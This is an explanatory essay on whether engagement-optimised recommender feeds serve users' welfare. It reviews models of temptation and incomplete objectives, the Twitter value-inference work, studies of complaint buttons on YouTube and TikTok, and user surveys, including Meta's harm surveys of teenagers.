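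Anwar and colleagues prove that it is optimal to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user might choose instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside alternative the user has at that moment. In practice the platform would have to estimate enrichment, which Anwar and colleagues do by assuming that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate an item than when they choose one. This is plausible, though people may also give high ratings to films they think they ought to like. Anwar and colleagues' method did better than methods that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. They say the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as the feed shows it.

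### A view counts once, however much it is worth

Engagement can also be a poor guide to welfare when users have no inner conflict, because it doesn't measure how much they gain from each item. Imagine an app with 100 users who each visit 100 times and are offered two videos per visit. A popular video has an 80% chance of appealing to any user, who gains 1 from watching it. A video about medieval music has an 80% chance of appealing to each of only ten users, but they gain 8 from watching it. On each visit, users watch the best video that appeals to them, or nothing if neither does.

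An engagement-maximising policy shows everyone two popular videos. At least one appeals on 96% of visits, so the app gets 9,600 views and its users get a total welfare of 9,600. Finding the music lovers would not lead them to watch any more videos, so maximising engagement gives no reason to look for them.

A utility-aware policy shows one popular video and one music video for the first five visits. After that, it shows music videos to users who have picked a music video and popular videos to everyone else. During the first five visits, the other 90 users have only one video that might appeal to them, so the app loses 72 views, or 0.75% of the total. Total welfare rises 69%, to about 16,200.

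Exploration loses so few views because the app always shows a popular video as well. If the app had room for only one video per visit, the same five-visit trial would reduce views by 4.5%. The size of the gain depends on the invented figure of 8 for how highly a few people would value the niche videos. The platform could never learn that value from view counts, so it has to learn it some other way. If it could do so and does not try, the music lovers suffer a harm in the sense used here, even if they never complain.

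### Objectives that leave something out

Any ranking formula leaves out some things that matter to users. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete objective. In the model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes.

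One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and wellbeing start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system raises both, and total utility rises at first. It peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system can still increase its objective, so it continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

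Their main theorem gives conditions under which the fall can be much worse. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each further gain in one attribute is worth less than the last or is harder to achieve. Full optimisation will then eventually push welfare below any given level, however bad, if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it leaves at least one out.

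So welfare can fall without limit only if an omitted attribute can. In the example it could not, and the loss was modest. People who quit a feed when it becomes bad enough limit their own losses, but this does not protect people who stay because their friends are there, or the pupil whose classmates share posts mocking him. The theorem also assumes that the system fully maximizes its objective. Companies change their formulas and add guardrails long before that, so the theorem is better read as a warning about the direction in which welfare is moving.

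Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the objective as conditions change. The designer should include the attributes that currently matter most relative to what must be given up to increase them, run the system for a short time, and then reassess the objective. At the start of the example, a little more revenue or engagement quality is worth seven times the diversity or wellbeing lost to get it, so the two-part objective is a good one. By the time all four attributes reach 5, further trades bring no gain, and the designer should stop.

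They prove that this procedure keeps improving welfare if the designer checks often enough to keep up with the system's changes and the system never reduces an omitted attribute without some gain in return. If the system might make such a reduction, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

The most doubtful assumption is that the designer can see the omitted attributes at every check and knows how much they matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call community wellbeing "extremely challenging to measure". Their other remedy, making the system hold every omitted attribute constant, is a kind of perfect guardrail and has the same difficulty. The mathematics gives a good reason to revise an objective regularly, but a company can't tell which way to revise it if it knows nothing about its users' wellbeing.

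Adding the missing attribute may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example about serving meals in which the objective rises with both the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction, yet reaches its highest achievable value when satisfaction is completely sacrificed. A "see less" term with too small a weight has the same weakness.

### Inferring value from return visits

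If people's behaviour during a session reflects both value and impulse, the timing of their return visits might distinguish the two. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), all at Meta, propose inferring utility from this timing. They assume that a session the user found useful makes return visits more likely for a long time, while the pull of a session that was only tempting fades quickly.

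The model is a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and each visit adds two boosts to the rate at which the user returns. One fades quickly and represents impulse, and the other fades slowly and represents utility. The size of each boost depends on what the user saw during the visit.

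For example, suppose two sessions each lead to 0.4 extra visits on average. If the impulse boost fades at a rate of 2 per day, 86% of its extra visits come within a day, and practically none come after a week. If the utility boost fades at 0.1 per day, only 10% come within a day, and half come after a week. With enough visits on record, the software can use this difference in timing to estimate which kinds of content lead to slow returns, and recommend more of them.

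Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the data determine the two boosts uniquely. In tests on synthetic data, their method recovered the two kinds of preference, and recommending by estimated utility gave simulated users much more utility than recommending by engagement. Synthetic data can't show whether the method's assumptions hold for real people.

The data identify a fast effect and a slow effect, but the slow effect represents utility only by assumption. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's presence may have little to do with their experience on the platform. How much this omission matters depends on the kind of habit. If someone opens the app every morning regardless of what it showed them the day before, the model can include those visits in the user's baseline rate, and they need not distort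 the estimates much. But if a particular kind of video builds a lasting habit, the model will count the lasting effect as utility, and the platform will recommend more of those videos.

Retention can also understate how much users value what they watch. Someone who finds a good video on fixing a tap may have no reason to come back for months. It would take long-running experiments to find out whether retention follows value closely enough in practice.

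### When the feed changes what people want

The models so far assume that people's preferences don't change. Suppose a woman rates history essays 8 out of 10 and outrage clips 3. Her feed switches from essays to clips, and after a year she rates the clips 9 and essays 4. A before-and-after survey would show her satisfaction rising from 8 to 9, even though her feed fell from 8 to 3 by her original ratings.

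When a feed changes a user's tastes, neither her earlier nor her later ratings are a neutral standard for judging it. Using her later ratings would reward a system for making users easier to please, while using her earlier ones would penalize a feed that taught someone to love opera. A control group could show that the feed changed her tastes, but not which tastes should count.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats this as a general problem for AI systems that aim to satisfy people. Designers usually represent a person's preferences with a single fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The paper proposes a model in which this function can change over time, including in response to the system's actions. The designer must specify which version of the person's preferences the system should serve at each moment.

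According to this analysis, common practice for recommenders that learn by trial and error most resembles objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or for keeping those preferences fixed. The paper then examines eight definitions of alignment that account for changing preferences. The framework is useful because it makes the designer's choice of standard explicit, but that choice is still a value judgement.

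Designers don't have to choose between the standards when both agree. If the woman had ended the year rating essays 7 and clips 5, her earlier and later selves would both have preferred the essays, and the case for changing the feed would not depend on which self designers trusted.

### Feedback among many users

Most of these models describe one user at a time. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this misses much of the problem. Quick emotional reactions are the easiest behaviour to predict, so algorithms learn mostly from them, and the feedback loop between ranking and behaviour produces more of them. Lerman argues that across millions of users this loop leads to polarisation and hostility between groups.

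Her best evidence for the loop is MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated unknown artists' songs, which were ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups. A song's quality, as measured in a control condition, poorly predicted its popularity. The experiment used no personalised ranking, so a platform could promote mediocre items even if it had no model of its users' impulses.

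Lerman's extension of the argument to polarisation and teenagers' mental health is more speculative. Her framework is conceptual and has no equations, so it doesn't specify when the loop would be harmless, and almost any bad outcome could be made to fit it. She also notes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health.

### Possibility, conditions and size

Kleinberg and colleagues' model provides a counterexample to the claim that more engagement always leaves users better off, and it does so without assuming a greedy company. Designers can also learn from the proofs which facts to look for, such as how many videos people watch after they would have liked to stop. But Kleinberg and colleagues do not measure moreishness (how strongly content draws people into consuming more) on any real platform, and whether more engagement helps the users of a given feed depends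 on how moreish its content is.

The theorems also cannot show how common the bad cases are. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* identifies conditions under which catastrophe is possible. It states that calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the objectives designers might choose, which its set-up does not include. For feeds, that would mean knowing which formulas companies are likely to write and what content they have to rank. The size of any loss to users is a separate empirical question, which experiments that measure wellbeing address more directly.

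## What clicks and complaints reveal about value

A platform's logs record what people did with each item, but not whether they were glad to see it. In their 2021 paper on validity, Milli and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate value from the logs and fitted it to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. The model makes explicit what a designer has to assume before inferring value from complaints.

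The data came from notifications that recommended a tweet, for example by telling a user that three people had liked it. Users could open the notification from their phone's home screen or from a tab in the app. They could then reply to the tweet, mark it as a favourite, repost it with or without a comment, follow a link or watch a video. Twitter also recorded how long they stayed on the tweet and whether they spent a lot of time in the app afterwards. Users could tap "See less often" in the tab, and they could switch off these notifications on their phones at any time.

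In the model, a hidden variable V equals 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 if not. The aim is to calculate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user valued it given everything they did. A recommender could then learn to predict this probability for new items, just as it learns to predict clicks, and nobody would have to choose a weight for each action.

Behaviour alone can't reveal V, so the model needs an anchor, a strong and explicit signal whose relation to value the designer assumes in advance. Milli and colleagues chose "See less often" and assumed that nobody taps it on a notification they value. This is plausible but not certain, because someone who enjoys a football club's tweets might still tap "See less often" if three notifications a day are too many.

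### How a complaint rate can identify value

Suppose people never complain about items they value, and complain about 2% of the items they don't. If they complain about 0.4% of the items they reply to, they must have valued 80% of those items, because 2% of the remaining 20% is 0.4%. In general, let r be the complaint rate for items with some behaviour, such as a reply. Let a be the complaint rate for the valued items among them, and c the rate for the unvalued ones. Then:

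share valued = (c − r)/(c − a)

Here the estimated share of replied-to items that users valued is (2 − 0.4)/(2 − 0) = 0.8, or 80%. But people sometimes reply because a tweet has made them angry, and angry people may complain more. If they complain about 4% of the unvalued items they reply to, the same 0.4% complaint rate implies that they valued 90% of the items they replied to. The complaint rate among replied-to items can't show which figure is right.

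Milli and colleagues made three assumptions about the anchor to settle this:

1. Complaints depend on value. Whatever else users have done, they are not equally likely to complain about valued and unvalued items. Otherwise c would equal a, and the formula would divide by zero.
2. A complaint comes last. It doesn't lead to any of the other behaviours in the model.
3. A complaint is equally good evidence about value whatever led up to it. Tapping "See less often" means the same thing whether or not the user opened the tweet first.

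They then drew a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that directly depend on it. Value, seeing the notification in the tab, and clicking or opening it each have an arrow to complaining. Since replying has no arrow to complaining, the model uses the same c for all unvalued notifications that users opened in the same way, whether or not they replied. Users who reply in anger would violate this assumption. Adding an arrow from replying to complaining would account for them, but the model would then need another way to estimate how often people reply to tweets they don't value.

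For each combination of behaviours, the two unknowns are how often it occurs with valued notifications and how often with unvalued ones. The logs show how often it occurs with and without a complaint. Once the complaint rates a and c are known, these two frequencies give two equations with one solution. Milli and colleagues prove that the data and assumptions together determine P(V | behaviours) uniquely, though the result can be wrong if the assumptions are.

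The model calculates c by dividing the number of complaints by the number of unvalued notifications, which nobody can count. Milli and colleagues estimated this number by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with others that an algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users opened 5% of the random notifications and 8% of the chosen ones. Out of 1,000 chosen notifications, users would open 80. Of the 500 unvalued ones, they would open 5%, or 25, so they must have valued the other 55, or 69% of those they opened.

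Milli and colleagues call this method a heuristic that gives a rough estimate. Under it, the model's figures for clicks and opens come from the comparison and the assumed 50%, not from complaints. Any extra clicks the algorithm attracted for reasons other than value would directly distort both figures.

### Results from three versions of the model

Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of their model to the same data. The simplest treats all behaviours as independent once value is known. The second includes prerequisites, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it, but assumes that opening or clicking doesn't directly affect complaining. The full model adds that effect. The table gives the probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour.

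| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | Prerequisites only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicked in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened from the home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Spent a lot of time in the app afterwards | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watched a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Stayed over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
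| Followed a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stayed over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Marked as a favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Reposted | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stayed over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Reposted with a comment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A probability can't be negative, so the negative values mean that a model's assumptions don't fit the data. Milli and colleagues replaced these values with zero in their main results. In the simplest model, the value for clicks was −1.194, which implies that users complained about clicked notifications roughly 4.4 times as often as they did about notifications in general. One likely reason is that users couldn't complain about notifications they never noticed.

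The model assumed a 0.5 probability that a user valued any given notification, and Milli and colleagues expected every behaviour except switching notifications off to raise it. In the version with prerequisites only, most behaviours lowered it. They found that users were more likely to tap "See less often" after clicking or opening, probably because they had to look at a tweet before they could judge it. After they added arrows to the model for this, all the probabilities they expected to exceed 0.5 did so.

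The added arrows were reasonable and made a large difference. The simplest model's results imply that users complained about tweets they had replied to about 1.3 times as often as about the average notification. The full model still gives a reply a value of 0.932, because its predicted complaint rate is high for unvalued tweets that users have opened. In the full model, a lot of time in the app is also strong evidence of value after a user opens a notification from the home screen (0.906), but not after a click in the tab (0.641), when the user was already in the app. A weighted sum with one fixed weight per behaviour could not capture this difference.

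These figures are better for comparing behaviours than for judging how many notifications people valued. If Milli and colleagues had assumed that users valued 20% of notifications instead of 50%, the same method would have given about 0.89 for a reply and 0.44 for a click, but the behaviours would have ranked in the same order.

Milli and colleagues present the sensible order of the results as evidence of validity based on internal structure, one of the five kinds listed in the testing *Standards*. But they had rejected an earlier version partly because its output looked wrong, so the final version's sensible output is weaker evidence. Some of the results are also debatable. Staying on a tweet for over 20 seconds counts as better evidence of value than reposting it, and reposting with a comment counts as certain proof, though people often do this to attack a tweet.

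It would have been more convincing to ask users whether they valued a random sample of notifications and compare their answers with the model's estimates. Milli and colleagues suggest checks of this kind but report none. They also report no evidence on consequences, such as whether fewer people complained or quit when Twitter chose notifications by estimated value.

An anchor also misses harms that people don't complain about. Suppose users watch 10,000 videos for more than 20 seconds each and later regret 3,000 of them, but complain about only three, or 0.03%. A model in which people complain about 2% of unvalued videos would put the share of valued videos at 98.5%, when the true share is 70%. Regretted viewing may well work like this, because people often realise only at the end of an evening that they watched too much, and no single video seems to deserve a complaint.

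### Who complains and who stays silent

Few people use the controls that platforms give them. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, most companies said that no more than a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than "follow". A 2022 Facebook analysis found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

Low use of a control doesn't show that few people want what it offers. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a Massachusetts lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. These percentages would have been about the same if everyone had a firm preference and acted on it, so about a third of people seem to have accepted whichever setting they were given. Some of them may not have cared, and others may not have known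 they could change it.

Many people don't know about the buttons for unwanted videos. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the results to match the age and sex of YouTube's American adult users. They found that 44% had not known about the "Not interested" button. Among people who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% said they had used it to remove them. If people with unwanted recommendations are as likely as anyone else to know about the button, fewer than half of them have used it for that purpose. Nearly everyone knew about the "Dislike" button, but only 38% of those with unwanted recommendations had used it to remove them.

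Even people who want to complain don't do so equally often. In 2021 and 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran an experiment on YouTube's recommendations with volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension gave five groups in six a "Stop Recommending" button. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video. That is about a third of those who had the button. These people had volunteered for a study of unwanted recommendations, so ordinary users would presumably reject fewer.

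Mozilla also tested whether people complain more when complaining is easier. YouTube's own controls needed at least two clicks, while the extension's button needed one. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, people with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, and people without it about 37 times. Rates varied so much between people that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla left out everyone who gave feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

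Excluding people who gave a lot of feedback is not ideal, because the button itself affects how much they give. But the ratio was about the same both times, so the button probably did roughly double the rate. Mozilla had assigned the groups at random, so there is no reason to expect that people with the button started out with worse recommendations. One company at the workshop reported that making controls easier to find and use can increase participation tenfold.

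Some people complain about posts that did them no harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and colleagues, which found Twitter users reporting tweets and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's complaints count. Some also give each user a trust score, which helps determine whether a report lowers a post's ranking at once or goes to a human reviewer.

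If a platform uses trust scores to discount frequent complainers without checking their reports, it could ignore the people who most need help. Someone whose classmates bully him every day might file dozens of reports a month, and so might someone with a grudge.

### Predicting complaints that nobody makes

Despite these faults, complaints can improve a feed. Facebook trained a model to predict whether a user would dislike a post, using signals such as taps on the X in the post's corner, and added the prediction to its ranking formula. In the company's test, which Cunningham and colleagues report from leaked documents, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3% compared with a control group. Ratings of whether posts helped them understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

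Because the model predicts whether each user will dislike each post, it can change the feed of someone who has never tapped the X. But people who complain may not share the tastes of people who don't. Facebook found the gains in survey answers, so it was not relying only on a fall in complaints. Milli and colleagues did not report a similar outside check for their model. Facebook's gains were small, though, and better ratings of individual posts don't show that people's wellbeing improved.

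Facebook also found that it could identify low-quality content by finding accounts whose posts drew negative reactions from a diverse set of users. This signal is probably harder to manipulate than a simple count of negative reactions, because a group with a shared grudge would have to recruit people unlike its own members.

### Whether the buttons work

People have little reason to complain if complaining changes nothing, so a button's effect influences how many complaints a platform receives. The Mozilla volunteers who had a "Stop Recommending" button all saw the same button, but its effect depended on their group. It did nothing in the control group, and in the others it sent YouTube one of four signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history.

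Researchers compared the videos people rejected with YouTube's later recommendations, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These percentages apply to pairs of videos that research assistants judged by hand, and most of these pairs were chosen with the help of software that predicted similarity. Across all pairs, only about 2.3% of recommendations in the control group were bad.

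According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube objected that its controls are meant to act on a particular video or channel, not to block a whole topic. The objection is partly fair, since someone who rejects one horror video may still want others, and Mozilla acknowledged that one rejection needn't rule out a topic forever. But "Don't recommend channel" didn't fully block even the rejected channel, which fell from about 0.4% of recommendations to 0.1% when it should have fallen to zero.

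Liu and colleagues found much larger effects on YouTube using automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then tried to remove that topic from its recommendations by repeating a single strategy 40 times. "Not interested" cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average, and "Don't recommend channel" cut it by 49%. After "Don't recommend channel", nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels the account had not blocked. None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

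Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, also found a large effect on TikTok. They created accounts that watched videos on one topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare how feeds changed when accounts with the same history behaved differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". This last share was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no personalisation.

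| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | YouTube | YouTube | TikTok |
| Who used the button | Volunteers | Automated accounts | Automated accounts |
| How often | About five rejections per person who made any | Up to 40 times on one topic | On every video they identified as being on the topic |
| Effect of "Not interested" | 11% of bad recommendations prevented | 88% less of the topic on the homepage | 84% fewer cooking videos than if the account had kept watching them |

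Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The automated accounts complained repeatedly about one topic and did little else, while Mozilla's volunteers complained occasionally and kept watching other videos. Mozilla also counted recommendations shown beside videos, where its own data and those of Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints have less effect. The experiments suggest that "Not interested" can work for someone who keeps pressing it, but that a typical user who presses it a few times may notice little change.

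Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens when someone goes back to watching a topic they had rejected. They ran five trials each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each trial, some accounts rejected the topic over 200 videos, and then half of them started watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse if this half then received significantly more videos on the topic than the half that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 trials when accounts had only skipped the videos, and in 5 of the 15 when they had used "Not interested".

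When a topic returns to someone's feed after they rejected it, whether the system has failed depends on the person. Someone who was briefly tired of recipes may be glad to see them again. Someone trying to stop gambling may watch one betting clip in a weak moment, and would be much better off if the system gave more weight to their earlier rejections. TikTok's logs would look the same in both cases. A platform could learn more by asking people whether they want to block a topic permanently than it does from a tap on "Not interested".

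TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may never find it. Kaplan and colleagues also caution that real people differ from a script because they like, share and follow, and are less persistent. A statistically significant change can still fall well short of what users expect when they press the button.

### What a rise in complaints can mean

If complaints go up after a platform introduces a new objective, the feed may have become worse for users. But complaints also rise when the complaint button becomes easier to use, when different people join, or when a group organises a campaign.

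| Explanation | What to look for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| More harm | Complaints rise under the new objective, with the same button and similar users | Assign users at random to the old or new objective |
| An easier button | Complaints rise on many topics as soon as the button changes | Assign users at random to the old or new button |
| Different users | The rate stays the same among people who were already there | Compare the same people before and after |
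| A campaign | Complaints arrive in bursts and target a few accounts | Check who is complaining and whether the feed had shown them the post |

If the button and the objective change at the same time, the platform needs to test all four combinations. For example, suppose people with the old button make 4 complaints per 1,000 posts under the old objective and 5 under the new one. With the new button, they make 8 and 10. Complaints have risen from 4 to 10, but most of the increase comes from the new button, which doubles the rate under either objective. The new objective raises the rate by 25%, and that increase may indicate harm.

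A platform should count complaints both per post shown and per person. If a new objective keeps people scrolling for twice as long, each person may complain twice as often even though the posts are no worse. The rate per post would be unchanged, but each person would have twice as many bad experiences.

Newcomers can raise the overall complaint rate without any change in how existing users feel. If long-standing users make 4 complaints per 1,000 posts they see and newcomers make 12, the overall rate will be 6 once newcomers see a quarter of all posts. The platform still can't dismiss the increase, because the newcomers might be teenagers whom the feed treats badly. In that case, the objective was unsuitable for them even before the rate rose.

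Organized complaint campaigns are harder to rule out, even with random assignment. If the new objective shows more posts by a politician whose opponents have agreed to report her, complaints will rise only in the group with the new objective, as they would if that group were shown worse posts. Investigators could check whether complaints also rise among people with no known link to the campaign, or ask a random sample of viewers about the same posts.

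A fall in complaints needs the same scrutiny. The feed may have improved, but the people who complained most may also have left, a redesign may have hidden the button, or users may have stopped pressing it because they saw no effect. One of Mozilla's volunteers wrote that "the algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long", and someone who believes this has little reason to keep complaining.

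## Asking users about posts, sessions and experiences

Many people never complain about what they see, so platforms also ask users directly. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has warned that ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from". Asking people afterwards can reveal whether they wanted to see such a post, which a log of what they looked at doesn't show.

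### From a few answers to a score for every post

Platforms ask a small random sample of users item-level survey questions, such as "Is this post worth your time?", about a small share of the posts they see. Cunningham and colleagues point out that random selection is an advantage because a small fraction of users produces most clicks and complaints, and people can game both. Survey answers can also be more specific than actions. Someone who clicks "like" on a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the Grammys or the dress, and the click doesn't show which.

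Users have answered survey questions about almost none of the posts a recommender could show them, so engineers train a model on the existing answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. The model uses information about the post, the user and the user's past engagement. Engineers then add the prediction to the post's score with a weight, as they do with the predicted chance of a like. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using such surveys.

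In the invented example from the first section, post A scored 0.20 on likes and comments and post B scored 0.34. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that this user would answer "yes" for A and a 40% chance for B. With a weight of 1 on the survey term, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.74, so A moves to the top. Any weight above 0.7 would also put A first.

These predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

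A weak prediction of which posts users value can noticeably improve a feed on average, even though it is often wrong about individual posts. Suppose users would say "yes" to half of all posts, and a model sorts the posts into a better half and a worse half. A correlation of 0.2 between the model's sorting and users' answers means that users would say "yes" to 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. The model is therefore wrong about four posts in ten, while a coin toss would be wrong about five. But 1,000 posts from the better half would include about 600 that users value, compared with about 500 in a random selection, and chance would seldom shift the 600 by more than about 30.

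However, averaging removes only random errors. Several platforms found that the same model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics, or for different users. If a model consistently overrates angry political posts, averaging over a million of them won't reduce the error. The remedy is to collect more answers where the model does badly.

Facebook's experience suggests that predicting users' survey answers can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company included predicted "worth your time" answers when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world".

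### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

The most detailed public comparison of engagement with stated preferences is the 2025 audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the 2021 notification model. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. In February 2023, each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order.

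People could take part up to four times. According to the audit's supplement, Milli and colleagues received 2,026 completed surveys and kept 1,730 after removing those in which respondents failed attention checks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

The table shows the main results. Emotion ratings start at 0 for "not at all". For feelings about a political side, 0 means "the same as before" and a negative number means worse than before. To make different outcomes comparable, the last column divides each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome typically varies between people.

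| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Share hostile to the other political side | 0.085 | about 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (yes = 1, no = −1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
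| The same, for political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking clearly favoured anger and hostility, although the typical tweet in either feed was not angry. Among political tweets alone, the author's anger was 0.75 SD higher in the engagement feed. Readers also felt slightly more sadness and anxiety with the engagement feed, as well as more happiness. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed Twitter tested whether its ranking brought users back.

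Users' stated preferences are more direct evidence about the objective. Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement feed, so the audit does not show that a chronological feed would have served them better. But they liked the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed. In the chronological feed, they wanted political tweets about as much as tweets in general, so the problem seems to be which political tweets the algorithm chose, rather than a general dislike of politics.

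Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each participant, they took the roughly 18 different tweets from both feeds and selected the ten that the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides than the engagement feed.

The simulated feed was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mostly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The simulated feed also didn't make readers feel significantly better about their opponents than the engagement feed did.

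This side effect may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues discuss an earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. It may also be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the simulated feed had much less of that hostility and no extra tweets from the reader's own side.

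The simulation probably overstates how well a platform could match people's stated preferences, because it ranked tweets by people's actual answers. A platform would have to predict those answers, and its predictions would perhaps have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. But it would also have thousands of candidate tweets instead of 18, and might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to see. Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effects over weeks or months are unknown.

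The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, though they would normally scroll past many. Years of recommendations had also influenced whom they followed, so the algorithm affected even the chronological feed.

### Asking about the past week

A user-level survey can measure harms that aren't tied to a single post. For example, it can ask people whether they have been bullied in the past week, which covers private messages and comments as well as the feed. It can also detect harm that software looking for harassment might miss, such as an apparently friendly message from someone's stalker.

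Meta ran a survey of this kind on Facebook and Instagram called TRIPS, short for "tracking reach of integrity problems survey". It measured the percentage of users who reported experiences such as bullying, nudity, misinformation and impersonation over the previous seven days. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Instagram compared users who had received recent product changes with a holdout group. The changes had not reduced the share of people who reported bullying but had made the bullying they reported less severe, so asking only whether it had happened would have missed the improvement.

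In the summer of 2021, Arturo Béjar, who had led online safety work at Meta, ran a larger survey on Instagram, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, obtained a copy, and its *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports that the team asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm. In the previous week, 30.3% said they had seen misinformation, 25.3% had witnessed hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm content.

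Teenagers were more likely than older adults to have experienced at least one harm. The share was 54.1% among users aged 13 to 15 and 57.3% among those aged 16 and 17, compared with 31.2% among those aged 45 and over. Béjar reports in *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* that 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances that week. Nearly one in five in that age group said they had seen unwanted nudity, according to The Straits Times' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude* (2026), which draws on a court filing.

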